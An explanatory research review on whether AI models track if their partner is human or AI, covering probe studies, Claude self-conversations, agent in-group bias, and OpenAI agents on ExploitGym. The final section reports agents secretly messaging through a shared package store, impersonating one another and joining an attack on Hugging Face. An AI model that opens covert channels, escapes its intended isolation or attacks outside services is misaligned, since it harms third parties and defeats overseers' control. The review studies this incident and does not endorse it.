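Some states may be easier for a model to put into words than others. According to Laubrock's brief description, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified a small subspace of representations that a model can verbalise, and found that post-training shapes what it contains. If a state marking the partner as an AI lay outside this subspace, a probe could detect it even though the model could not report it, so the missing report would not have to mean concealment.

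### What models represent about their users

Research on how models represent their users comes closer to the question than research on how they represent a text's author, because a user answers back. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, such as whether the user's intentions were benign. They then compressed the model's activations for that conversation into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model, which saw only the questions. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first, which produced a short description of the user that they could read and edit.

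Editing the models' internal state about the user changed their behaviour. In Llama, the edits flipped 78% of the answers they targeted, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size, but the edits also flipped 37% of the answers about other traits. When the researchers edited the user's apparent intentions from hostile to benign, Llama refused 62% of harmful requests instead of 98%, even though the requests were the same.

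But Holmov and colleagues did not examine whether a model represents its user as a human or an AI. The 13 traits they examined include gender, income, mood and trust in AI. The average user in their results was a European man with a middle income, and an AI partner would also have been assigned a gender and an income.

Adding "human or AI" to the list would be easy. But the method learns from a model's answers about the user, so it would still miss a state that distinguishes AIs from people if the answers didn't use it, as in Laubrock's models.

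Two other results show that high probe accuracy can be misleading. In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues trained probes that identified a user's age, gender, education or social status with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording of the conversations did almost as well, so the probes' accuracy does not show that the model had formed a representation of its user. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on openly stated traits had F1 scores of at least 0.98 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

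An experimenter therefore can't just tell a model what its partner is and look for the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". These prompts differ both in what they tell the model about its partner and in whether it is taking a test. A probe trained on them might respond to either difference, and might find nothing when an AI partner starts chatting and the model hasn't been told what it is.

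### The experiment that is missing

To find out whether a model tracks if it is talking to a person or an AI, a researcher would have to record its activations during conversations with both. She could use an open model, again called A, and tell it only to have a conversation. Its partners would chat with it for ten turns about set topics through the same interface, without saying what they are. *Don't Ask* (2026) is a precedent for half of this design. It had Gemini 2.5 Flash play a human user in ten-turn conversations and took measurements at every turn. The design also needs a matching set of conversations with real people.

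She records A's activations just before each reply and trains a probe on those from conversations with some of the partners. She then tests the probe on new people, new AI models and new topics, and compares it with a classifier that uses only the partners' words. She also needs to check the probe separately at different turns, because a direction may not keep its meaning as a conversation goes on (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026).

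A successful probe could still be responding to the style of the latest message. To test this, her software replaces every partner's sixth message with "Sure, go on." The latest message is then identical in every conversation, so any difference the probe still finds in A's state must come from earlier turns.

Even then, A might be representing the conversation rather than the partner. To test this, some conversations have a new partner take over halfway and write "Maya here, taking over from Tom." A can learn from this line that the partner has changed, but not whether either partner is an AI. If A's state represents its current partner, it should soon depend mostly on Maya's messages and little on Tom's. If the state only reflects how much AI-like prose the transcript contains, Tom's messages should continue to affect it.

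She also wants to know whether A's answers use the state. After each turn, she copies the transcript and asks A in the copy whether its partner is an AI, so the question never enters the real conversation. She can then compare the d′ of A's answers with the probe's. Given Opus's results in the pilot, she should use A's graded preference as well as its one-word verdict.

Finally, she sets the state to "AI" in conversations with people and looks for changes in what A does without being asked. If A's behaviour changes, and neither random changes nor changes along a direction for formal writing have the same effect, then how A treats its partner depends on the state.

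A could pass all of these tests and still answer "human" whenever she asked. In that case, it would have tracked what its partner was and acted on it without being able to say so. Any well-equipped laboratory could run the experiment on open models. Outsiders can't record or change the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so only the developers of those models could run it on them.

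## What do conversations between models show when they know the other is an AI?

Some of the best-known remarks by one AI about another come from models that didn't have to infer from the conversation what the other was. They learned it from the set-up or found evidence in their surroundings. These logs are poor evidence that models can recognise another AI from conversation, but they show what models do once they know.

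### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". It described the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, one that conversations drift into and stay in.

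Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation and "recognition" about 38 times. "Recognition" appeared in all but one of the conversations and never more than 133 times, so no single conversation could have inflated its average much. Some emoji averages are less representative. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total.

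Near the end of one transcript, a copy wrote that "consciousness recognizes consciousness". Taken literally, this means that both speakers are conscious and that one has perceived this in the other, which is a much stronger claim than that both are AIs. But when Anthropic interviewed Opus 4 about its welfare, the model's default answer was that it did not know whether it was conscious, so what it said on the subject depended on the situation. The experiment paired every copy with another copy, so it can't show whether a copy would have written the same line to a person.

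### What each copy knew about its partner

None of the instructions Anthropic quotes mentions a partner. But in every opening message it prints, the first speaker greets "another AI" or remarks that two AI models are talking. The other copy hadn't written anything yet, so this information probably came from some other part of the set-up.

The models may not have known they were talking to copies of themselves. One instance of Opus 4 wondered whether it and its partner might process information differently. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, asked its partner what kind of model it was.

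In an informal experiment reported in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Zhang connected two Claudes without telling either that the other was an AI. Each had the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", and the conversation started with "Hello there". The first copy offered help, as it would to a customer. The second received this offer as a user's message and objected that it was Claude. The two then argued about which of them was the assistant.

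In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 conceded after two exchanges that it must be the human user, and it spent the rest of the conversation asking for advice about working from home and describing its trouble with household chores. When Anthropic connected two copies of the same model in the more open-ended set-up, consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations. The two experiments also used different instructions, so the disclosure may not explain all of the difference. Still, two copies of Sonnet 4 can evidently talk for a long time without either treating the other as a fellow AI.

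Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave up its claim to be Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 usually inferred within a few turns that both parties were probably AIs, and began to address the person who had set up the conversation. Nobody had told it that its partner was an AI, but it had strong clues, because the partner wrote like an assistant in the user's turn and said it was Claude.

A person could have typed the same things, and Zhang sometimes took over one side to do so. In one run, the instructions told each copy that it was the only real Claude and that an impostor would claim otherwise. Zhang, posing as the other copy, quoted the exact wording of a tool description. Opus reasoned that only the experimenter would know the wording, so it must be talking to the experimenter. It was right, but the quotation was hardly any evidence that the speaker was human, because another Claude with the same instructions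 would also have known the wording. Zhang ran these conversations over a weekend and did not report how often each outcome occurred.

### Why the talk turned to consciousness

The choice of subject is fairly easy to explain. A model that is free to discuss anything has little to go on except that the other speaker is an AI, and stories about machines meeting each other often deal with whether machines can think or feel. The questions that *Discover* fed to ALICE and Jabberwacky in 2007 steered their conversation in much the same way. On the role-play view of Shanahan and colleagues, the model is continuing a familiar kind of scene.

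This doesn't explain why the conversations became so extreme or why they were so alike. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalled that basically all of them went from consciousness to gratitude and then to something like bliss. The interviewer raised the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that a feedback loop amplifies a small initial leaning.

Invented numbers show how little leaning this would take. Suppose that 1% of the first message is spiritual in tone, and that each copy replies with slightly more of the same:

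spiritual share of a reply = 1.15 × spiritual share of the message before it

If the share starts at 1% and grows by 15% with each message from a model, it is still below 3% after 7 messages but reaches 66% after 30. If a person writes every second message and cuts the share by a fifth each time, each pair of messages multiplies it by 0.92 (1.15 × 0.8). The share then falls to 0.3% after 30 messages, so the same model would seem ordinary to its users.

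Two of Anthropic's other results fit this account. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. The spiritual language also doesn't depend on a free conversation between two copies. It appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. In one of these tests, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network for an auditor trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

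The option to leave also helps explain the silences. A copy in a fixed 30-turn conversation has to send something on every turn, even when it has nothing to add, so it may send "[Silence]" or a blank message. The copies that could leave did not do this.

Feedback can't explain why the models leaned towards gratitude and mysticism rather than another subject. Anthropic reports that it did not train the model for this behaviour, but training that rewards warmth, agreement and curiosity could have produced a slight leaning. To test the feedback account, a researcher could give Opus 4 single messages with different amounts of spiritual language and measure whether each reply contains a little more than the message it answers.

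Another possible explanation is that the copies were describing something real. The transcripts can't rule this out, but they hardly support it, because two models with a small leaning and no subjective experience would probably write the same phrases. Anthropic also explained the set-up to Opus 4, gave it the transcripts and asked what it thought of them. The model expressed wonder and claimed to connect with much of what it read. Since it had been told who wrote the transcripts, its reaction is not evidence of self-recognition.

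### The same set-up with later models

In 2026, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, again between two copies of the same model. The instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common main topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
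| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Exchanges of single emojis (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, and the bliss ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The average number of emojis per conversation varied even more, from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

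All of these models had the same freedom and an AI as a partner, so having an AI partner can't account for the differences between them, which must come mainly from how Anthropic built and trained each model. Mythos Preview also notes in its printed openings that two AI models are talking, but consciousness is rarely the main topic of its conversations. This suggests that learning its partner is an AI doesn't naturally lead a model to declare a shared consciousness. Anthropic is unsure whether such differences amount to personalities in any meaningful sense or are just trained habits of style.

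The change of subject is smaller than the table suggests. Mythos Preview mostly discusses uncertainty about its own experience. One conversation opens with a request for the partner to describe its experience without giving the rehearsed answer. The 2025 count included any conversation that explored consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of the copies' existence, so it would probably have included this one. The later count assigned each conversation to its main topic, so the 2025 figure of 90% to 100% for Opus 4 is not comparable with the figures in the table.

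Each model talked only to copies of itself, so we can't separate the effect of its own tendencies from that of its partner's. Pairing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 would show whether a conversation still fills with emojis when only one of the models tends to use them.

The older models' livelier conversations don't show that they were better at recognising AIs. Anthropic separately tested something closer to that ability, using transcripts from its programming assistant, Claude Code. A model received summaries of a user's messages and wrote full messages from them. The same model then had to tell the real user's transcript from the imitation. More capable models did better, even though they also wrote better imitations. Mythos Preview used typing errors, abrupt commands and long file paths effectively when imitating users, while Haiku 4.5 often mistook these features for signs of an AI.

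### A belief that changes how agents share

A model can talk about sharing a nature with another AI without treating it any differently. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents' treatment of others depends on what they take those others to be. It adapted a classic social psychology experiment in which people divide rewards between two others and tend to favour their own group, even when the groups are arbitrary.

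The experiment used 64 language model agents, each described as a student at the same school. In one version, the researchers split the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, all 64 formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans, although no humans took part.

On each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which gave points to two students. In one set of payoffs, column 1 gave 18 points to the first student and 6 to the second, column 7 gave both 12, and column 13 gave them 7 and 18. When the first student belonged to the agent's own group and the second to the other group, choosing a column below 7 favoured the agent's own group. For comparison, the agents also divided points between two members of the same group. Two other sets of payoffs changed how many points the second student lost for each point the first gained.

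The table shows the average column the agents chose when the two students came from different groups. The figure in brackets is the average when both came from the agent's own group.

| Loss to the other student per point gained | Both groups are agents | Other group said to be human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 (6.78) | 6.73 (6.70) |
| 1 point | 4.17 (6.84) | 6.72 (6.91) |
| Half a point | 2.84 (6.78) | 6.95 (7.05) |

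When both groups were agents, they favoured their own side by two to four columns. With one-for-one payoffs, their average choice was close to column 4, which gives 15 points to a member of their own group and 9 to a member of the other. When they believed the other group was human, they shared almost equally, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant.

These agents treated partners they believed were human more fairly than they treated agents from another group, which is the opposite of solidarity among AIs. Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general bias towards their own group from human writing, and that a learned norm of fairness to humans suppresses this bias when they think a human is involved.

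The agents' behaviour followed what they took the others to be, even when the task still described them as human. When the researchers led agents to doubt that the supposed humans were real, the bias returned with all three sets of payoffs. With one-for-one payoffs it ranged from 0.6 to 4.3 columns, depending on how the researchers had created the doubt. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the word "human" might have prompted more careful answers without any lasting belief about the other group. That explanation was possible because one version gave the agents an explicit statement about humans, while the other relied mainly on group labels.

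This meets one condition for having found something out, which is that the state must affect what the system does. Choi and colleagues saw a similar effect when models adapted their explanations to a partner whose name they knew. But the models did not find out what their partner was in either case. The agents had no messages from the "humans" to judge, so they could not have discovered that the "humans" were only a description.

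### "We've found other agents!"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents found other agents without anyone introducing them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each to work alone. But the agents all installed software through the same package store, Artifactory, which did not keep its users' activity separate. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through it, and around 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and private reasoning.

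The earliest clues were only traces in the store's record of the packages its users had fetched, which let an agent see that others were at work. A human programmer installing a package would presumably leave similar traces, but OpenAI used this store for its agents, so another agent was a good guess. An agent could have called every user an agent, as the invented Bot Z would, and usually been right.

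One agent, later known as PHASEONE10841, found it could create folders in the store. It reasoned that other agents might have the same or related tasks and that they could all leave messages in the folder names. After deciding that its exercise was impossible, it created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The replies were much better evidence than the traces, because they answered technical questions about exercises that hardly anyone outside the test would have been discussing.

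Agents that arrived later found a board full of such messages. One reacted with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" and added that it had found other agents. Santos Paulo (2026), in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, reports that the agent posted this on the board, but METR presents it as part of the agent's private reasoning, not a greeting to the others. METR says agents often reacted with excitement, but its researchers relied on AI agents to search the huge transcripts for examples, so the quotations don't show how common each reaction was.

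The agents inferred that they were talking to other agents from where a message was posted and what it was about, rather than from the tidy paragraphs and dense punctuation that a judge might look for. A typical message was a string of capitals and underscores that named an exercise and asked for help. An agent could also test its conclusion by posting a question and waiting for a useful answer. Instructions to write more like a person, which let AIs pass as human in several experiments, would not have hidden an agent on this board.

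An OpenAI engineer with access to the store could still have created a folder with the same kind of name, and the agents would probably have taken the engineer for another agent. We can't tell from the board how often the agents would mistake a person for an agent. They were right about the authors METR examined, since its researchers could trace almost every message to the agent that had sent it.

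The agents still made mistakes about one another. PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own message had prompted them. Agents also called one another "exact duplicates", meaning that they had the same exercise, not that they were copies of the same model. About 95% of the agents in the attack did run on the same model, an unreleased one that OpenAI was using for research.

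Agents had more trouble knowing which other agent they were dealing with. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. That day, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key and attached to each message a code that only the holder of the matching private key could produce. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in total. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of the private key, who could have been a human.
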